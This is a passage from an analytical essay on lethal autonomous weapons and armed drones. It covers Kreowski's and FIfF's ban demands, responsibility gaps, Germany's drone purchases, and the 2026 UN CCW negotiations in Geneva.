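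Sparrow and Kreowski disagree about how independent the machine is. Sparrow assumes a weapon so autonomous that its choices no longer count as the programmer's or the commander's. Kreowski denies that any weapon is this autonomous, and he is plainly right about weapons that follow written rules. A learning system may do things that nobody foresaw, but that doesn't excuse the people who release it. Someone who lets a strange dog loose in a playground is to blame for the bites *because* he didn't know what it would do. That leaves carefully tested weapons that still fail in a way nobody could have expected. The steering of an ordinary missile can fail like this too, and most people would call it an accident.

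Even when a human gives the order to kill, there is no guarantee that anyone will answer for the death. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi and nine others, seven of them children, whose names FIfF and its partners list in their statement. The Pentagon decided not to punish anyone. Kreowski had noted in 2011 that many war crimes of recent decades were never brought to court.

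In its 2024 memorandum, FIfF rejects lethal drones and autonomous weapons on principle, and also every weapon system for which nobody can clearly assign responsibility. Kreowski, one of the memorandum's three contacts, had no trouble finding culprits in 2011. He can consistently hold that there are culprits and that armies should not have weapons that make them hard to identify, because people can be guilty without a court being able to establish who they are. Data suppliers, programmers, testers, buyers and officers all contribute to an attack, and each can blame the others. According to Verfassungsblog's *Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (2024), Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross have warned of such gaps in responsibility, partly because officers who work with automated systems slip into a routine. Kreowski could not also accept Sparrow's argument,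 because commanders cannot be war criminals if it is unfair to blame them.

### Refusing the work

If developers share in the decision to kill, they can also refuse to take part. Kreowski wrote in 2015 that he hoped computer scientists would refuse "this madness" wherever and however they could.

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire, but the Pentagon continued the programme with other suppliers. Kreowski reports in his 2025 article in FIfF-Kommunikation that the Pentagon now uses the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, all over the world.

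Another difficulty is that researchers whose civilian work has military uses, such as improving image recognition for cars, may never get a military request to turn down. Kreowski himself observed in 2015 that the armed forces need robotics, AI and the analysis of large amounts of data, the same fields that civilian funders were promoting. According to his slides, the editors of the NATO volume on autonomous systems even recommend using civilian developments because they are faster and cheaper.

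### Killing people as numbers

The objections so far have mostly been that machines make bad decisions or that nobody answers for them. In *Sind autonome Waffensysteme ethisch vertretbar?*, Koch asks whether moral duties also forbid such weapons whatever the consequences. If they do, even a weapon that never hit the wrong person would be unacceptable.

Kreowski rarely argues in this way. In 2011, he answered the question of whether machines *may* decide over life and death with an unqualified no, but then tried to justify it by the limits of computer science. In his slides, he calls it perverse to give machines procedures for such decisions because they neither work flawlessly nor meet ethical requirements, an objection that weakens as the programs improve.

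The best reply to this argument is Arkin's, that machines only have to do better than soldiers. In an interview for bpb, Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, Thomas Reintjes adds that people rape and loot in war and machines have no desire to do either. One soldier Abraham interviewed said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. This reply works in principle, though nobody has yet shown that machines do better in battle. But the same soldier went on, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." A system with no desire for revenge also has no pity, and the people who use it may not feel the hesitation that sometimes saves a life.

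AI researchers made the other objection most plainly in an appeal published in FIfF-Kommunikation as *Die Bewaffnung von Drohnen für die Bundeswehr stoppen* (2021). They wrote that a machine "sees" a person only as a long list of numbers and does not "understand" the value of a human life, so killing should never run automatically by algorithmic formulas. They raised unreliability and bias as a separate point.

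But an artillery shell cannot detect whom it will hit, and gunners fire at coordinates and kill people they have never seen. The laws of war allow this. If an accurate autonomous weapon would spare ten civilians whom a shell would kill, it is hard to justify their deaths by saying that a human should aim. Koch writes that the debate ultimately leads back to whether, and how far, violence is permissible, and the comparison with artillery supports his view.

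Unlike a shell, an autonomous weapon classifies a particular person as someone to kill. It is reasonable to find this worse, even if the classification is correct. But the same objection applies to Lavender, which marked people from their data, even though an officer approved the strike. According to a report by Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz (2026), a German privacy association, Rehak sees the American signature strikes as a forerunner of Lavender, and people gave the orders in those strikes too. Anyone who accepts the researchers' argument has reason to oppose all of these killings, and a ban limited to weapons that fire without a human order would not be enough.

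## The ban: what Kreowski and FIfF demand, and the UN talks

Kreowski and FIfF want a ban that would include armed drones under human control as well as autonomous weapons. Kreowski began in 2011 with a narrower demand, that states ban autonomous weapons as they had banned landmines and biological and chemical weapons.

Those bans have had mixed results. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can visit factories and depots. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. In 1997 a group of states agreed on a treaty against anti-personnel mines without the United States, Russia or China. Far fewer armies use such mines today, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left the treaty because they want mines to defend themselves against Russia.

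### The letter, the appeal and the memorandum

In 2020 the Bundestag seemed about to arm German drones for the first time. The governing parties had agreed in 2018 to lease five Israeli Heron TP drones and to let parliament decide, after a thorough legal and ethical review, whether to arm them. Kreowski wrote in FIfF-Kommunikation that this review had so far been minimal at best. The Christian Democrats, the FDP and the AfD wanted the weapons, the Greens and the Left did not, and he expected the Social Democrats (SPD) to give in.

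He therefore sent the members of the Bundestag an open letter on behalf of FIfF's board, asking them to vote no. He wrote that armed drones had already killed thousands of civilians in other countries' wars. They terrorise people by circling for hours over inhabited areas, and their crews must rely on unclear images to decide whether to fire. He also feared that armed drones would provoke attacks on German troops. He ended the letter by asking for a ban on armed drones "and all the more so" on autonomous weapons.

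Researchers, particularly at the University of Oxford, started the next appeal, published on 1 November 2021. They addressed it to the leaders of the SPD, the Greens and the FDP, who were negotiating a new coalition. Several FIfF members were among the first to sign. The version in FIfF-Kommunikation does not list the signatories, so it does not show whether Kreowski was among those first signers. The appeal called for an immediate stop to the spread of armed drones and a ban on both kinds of weapon. It warned that if a military incident or a false alarm activated an autonomous weapon, nobody could stop the escalation. FIfF's founders had a similar fear about early-warning computers in 1984.

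The 2024 memorandum is FIfF's own, and the association invites others to sign it. Besides the ban on lethal drones and autonomous weapons, FIfF demands:

- control of all weapons based on information technology, with far-reaching disarmament as the aim
- a ban on offensive cyber weapons
- a moratorium on AI in military systems
- an end to the further development of military systems for reconnaissance, surveillance and decision support.

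FIfF writes that almost all modern weapon systems contain such technology, so this is close to a demand for general disarmament. A peace organisation can reasonably ask for that, but it is too broad for a treaty on one kind of weapon. The last demand could do harm if states met only that one, because an army that stopped improving its reconnaissance but kept fighting would know less about who is in a building before it fired.

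FIfF also campaigns with ten other organisations in a German working group against armed drones. The group's demands include closing the American air base at Ramstein, which helps relay drone missions. Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition for a treaty on autonomous weapons, has the narrower aim of keeping the use of force under human control, and does not seek to ban drones that a person pilots.

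### One software update away

FIfF and the signatories of the 2021 appeal treat armed drones and autonomous weapons together for a technical reason. According to the appeal, a software update alone could turn any modern remotely piloted armed drone into a fully autonomous weapon, and nobody can prove whether a drone has had the update.

The first half of this is mostly right. When a drone operator orders a strike, the order reaches the drone as data, and the onboard electronics pass it on to the missile. A program on board could produce the same command. The drone already has a camera and a missile, so the missing part is a program that picks targets. A crude one, which fires at anything warm that moves in a certain area, would be quick to write. A program that reliably told soldiers from farmers would be much harder, and it might need better sensors and a faster computer than the drone has.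 An army could therefore make the switch quickly with a software update only if it didn't care whom it hit.

A treaty banning these weapons would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count the missiles under a wing, but they cannot tell from outside whether a person or a program will fire them. Even if they read the whole program, the army could load another one after they left. Watching an attack may not settle the question either. The appeal cites a 2021 UN report on a drone in Libya that had probably attacked without human control, though the UN could not confirm this.

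The signatories conclude that governments should stop at a point where others can still check what they do. Other states can verify a parliament's decision not to arm drones, but the slow growth of autonomy happens inside software, where it is harder to check. This is a good argument for an early ban, but also an argument against the ban Kreowski wanted in 2011. That ban would have let states keep armed drones if they promised that a person would order each strike, and the other parties to the treaty would have had to trust them.

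The arming of drones has also become harder to check since then. In 2020 the German debate was about five large aircraft that cost more than a billion euros to lease. In Ukraine, soldiers hang grenades from small commercial drones, and factories there build millions of drones a year. Inspectors could not keep track of these, and the chance to stop early has passed. The argument also extends well beyond drones, because a software update could in principle give a remotely controlled gun turret or a warship the same ability.

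A ban that nobody can fully verify may still be worth having. The UN's 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons has no inspectors, yet armies have largely kept to it. Armies buy weapons through public budgets, write manuals and train thousands of people, so a large programme that breaks a treaty is hard to hide for long, at least in a democracy. A treaty could also require every armed drone to keep a tamper-proof record of who authorised each strike. The record would help investigators after a suspicious attack, but the state under suspicion would have to hand over secret combat data, and an army determined to cheat would try to forge the record.

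### Protecting soldiers

Supporters of armed drones mainly argue that they protect soldiers. Kreowski found this argument so repetitive that he listed it three times in a row in his 2020 article. In the letter, he replied that if German soldiers abroad were unprotected, it was irresponsible to send them. He added that, according to FIfF's information, none had been killed in action in the previous ten years. This last claim is wrong, since attacks in Afghanistan killed several German soldiers in 2011 and another died in a firefight there in May 2013.

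He has a better point when he asks how many attacks five drones could stop at two locations. He also suggests protecting soldiers by not sending them abroad. Parliament could do that, but the suggestion doesn't help troops it has already sent.

The war in Ukraine has further weakened the letter's argument. Kreowski wrote that armed drones were no use for defending Germany because they would probably never get permission to fly in European airspace. The German air force has flown the Heron TP drone from Jagel in northern Germany since 2024, and Ukraine uses armed drones mainly to defend its own territory.

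Armies also want more autonomy because of jamming. In Ukraine, both sides jam radio links, so a drone that depends on its operator may lose contact just before it reaches the target. Some drones therefore lock on to a target that the operator has chosen and fly the last stretch alone. Activists report a few cases in which drones chose targets themselves, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but armies have not yet deployed such drones widely. A treaty could forbid drones that choose their own targets and still allow those that only fly themselves to a target a person has chosen. A ban on all armed drones would deprive Ukraine of one of its main defences, and Russia would be unlikely to obey it.

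Speed is another reason for autonomy. Fersen (2026) points in *Genfer Killerroboter-Konferenz* to air defences and to protection systems on tanks, which destroy incoming projectiles without waiting for a person. A ban on weapons that select *human* targets would still allow these defences, but FIfF's memorandum makes no exception for them. Taken literally, it would also forbid the automatic modes of the Patriot systems that protect Ukrainian cities from missiles.

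Even the narrower ban has no clear boundary here. In the 2003 Iraq war, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and the battery shot it down, killing both crew members. Fersen reports the Red Cross's view that the longer a weapon operates and the larger the area it covers, the harder it is to predict whom it will hit. Limits on time and area might therefore work better in a treaty than a definition of autonomy, and they would allow a tank to defend itself for a few seconds.

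### National rules and German purchases

Governments that reject a ban usually promise to keep people in control under their own rules. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper by the Bundestag's research service, sets out what such control involves. The people in charge need to understand the system, foresee what it will do, monitor it and be able to intervene effectively, and it must be possible to assign responsibility to someone. The paper deals separately with swarms and with weapons that have lost their data link, because these are the cases where people have the least chance to intervene. Jamming makes lost links common.

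In the letter, Kreowski doubted that national promises would last. He asked what the government's pledge never to use autonomous weapons would be worth once such weapons existed and people called for them to protect soldiers. His worry is fair, because a government can rewrite its own guidelines without asking anyone. States can also leave treaties, as those five countries did with the landmine treaty, but they have to give public notice.

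Events in Germany have partly proved him right. In December 2020 the SPD refused after all to arm the Heron TP drone. But a year later the new coalition agreed to allow armed drones, weeks after the researchers had appealed to its negotiators. In April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the responsible Bundestag committees approved 140 missiles for the drones.

Since then the German armed forces have also ordered attack drones that fly into their targets and explode. They bought some for testing from the German companies Helsing and Stark in 2025, and the Bundestag's budget committee approved much larger orders in 2026. Helsing says that its HX-2 can search for targets, recognise them again and attack them without a data link, and that a human stays in charge of all critical decisions. Helsing is therefore advertising a drone that can operate without a person, and whether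 a human decides depends largely on settings and orders, which is very close to what the signatories of 2021 warned about.

Germany still officially wants to ban autonomous weapons. In 2018 the governing parties wrote that they rejected autonomous weapons "removed from human control" and wanted to ban them worldwide. Two years later, Kreowski complained that Germany was not among the 30 states supporting a ban at the UN. He demanded that the government finally keep its promise.

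The contradiction is smaller than it looks because the government's promise rules out very little. Armies nearly always say that people control their weapons, so Germany can reject weapons beyond all human control and still buy almost anything on the market. The 2021 coalition narrowed the promise further by adding the word "completely". In the UN talks, Germany and France proposed a political declaration in 2017 that would not have been legally binding. Germany later moved towards binding rules and in 2023 voted for the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. But it was not among the seven states that formally proposed treaty negotiations in October 2026.

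### How a few states can block a treaty

Those negotiations were to take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which dates from 1980 and has 128 ratifications. Løvold (2026) explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that the convention is only a framework, and its rules are in five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. Magnus Løvold follows the talks closely but is not a neutral observer, since he writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for new international law.

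Kreowski wrote in 2020 that states had been discussing a ban there for ten years, but they first met on the subject in 2014. They decide by consensus, which in practice gives each state a veto. A state that objects to a treaty can refuse to let negotiations begin, or accept them only with a mandate so vague that they need not produce a treaty. States adopted the most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003.

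For years the states left the subject to a group of government experts instead of negotiating. In 2023 they told the experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. The Dutch chair then wrote a draft and revised it after each round of comments, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the research arm of Stop Killer Robots. The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. Løvold calls it heavily watered down, and *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?".

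Support for new rules had meanwhile grown far beyond the figures Kreowski reported. The later counts come from Automated Decision Research, Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026), and Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

| Date | States | What they supported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 26 | A ban | Kreowski |
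| 2020 | 30 | A ban | Kreowski |
| September 2025 | 42 | Negotiations based on the Dutch draft | Automated Decision Research |
| September 2026 | Over 70 | Negotiations based on the draft elements | Automated Decision Research |
| October 2026 | 163 | A UN resolution calling for negotiations on "an instrument" | Løvold |
| November 2026 | 98 | A legally binding instrument | Stop Killer Robots |

The figures, which range from 26 states to 163, do not all measure support for the same thing. The first two count states that wanted a ban, though China, which the campaigners included, wanted to forbid only the use of the weapons, not their development. A legally binding instrument could ban a few weapons and regulate the rest, and the resolution of October 2026 did not require the instrument to be binding. More states now want rules, but many of them want weaker rules than Kreowski does.

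Only the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against the resolution, and nine states abstained. Five votes cannot block a resolution in the General Assembly, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision there.

### Geneva, November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding agreement by the end of the year, and in August the UN and the Red Cross had appealed to states again. In *Maschine am Abzug*, Rohrbach (2026) called the conference perhaps the last chance to ban automated killing.

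The seven states, led by no great power and including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the responsible committee, proposed 30 days spread over two years, with a draft by 2028. A clear majority supported this plan early in the week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes what happened to it:

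- By Thursday evening, delegates had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which mark text that is still in dispute.
- On Friday afternoon they discussed a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone could explain.
- During the night, supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" and offered an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
- At about two in the morning, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions".
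- By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

States will therefore spend two more years working out an instrument whose content and legal status are undecided. They might still produce a binding protocol in 2028, but Russia or the United States could veto it then too. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement", though she conceded that people could take a more negative view. ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Kreowski saw no ban in sight in 2023, and states have still not agreed on one.

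Løvold concludes that states which are serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the CCW. States did this with the landmine treaty of 1997 and the cluster munitions treaty of 2008, after talks inside the CCW had produced too little. Many of the 98 states could agree on a text in the same way, without giving any state a veto.

Such a treaty would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel, which develop and use many of these weapons. It could still affect what its members buy and what companies in member countries build and export. Germany joined both earlier treaties although the United States stayed out, so American opposition alone would not excuse Germany from the promise it made in 2018.
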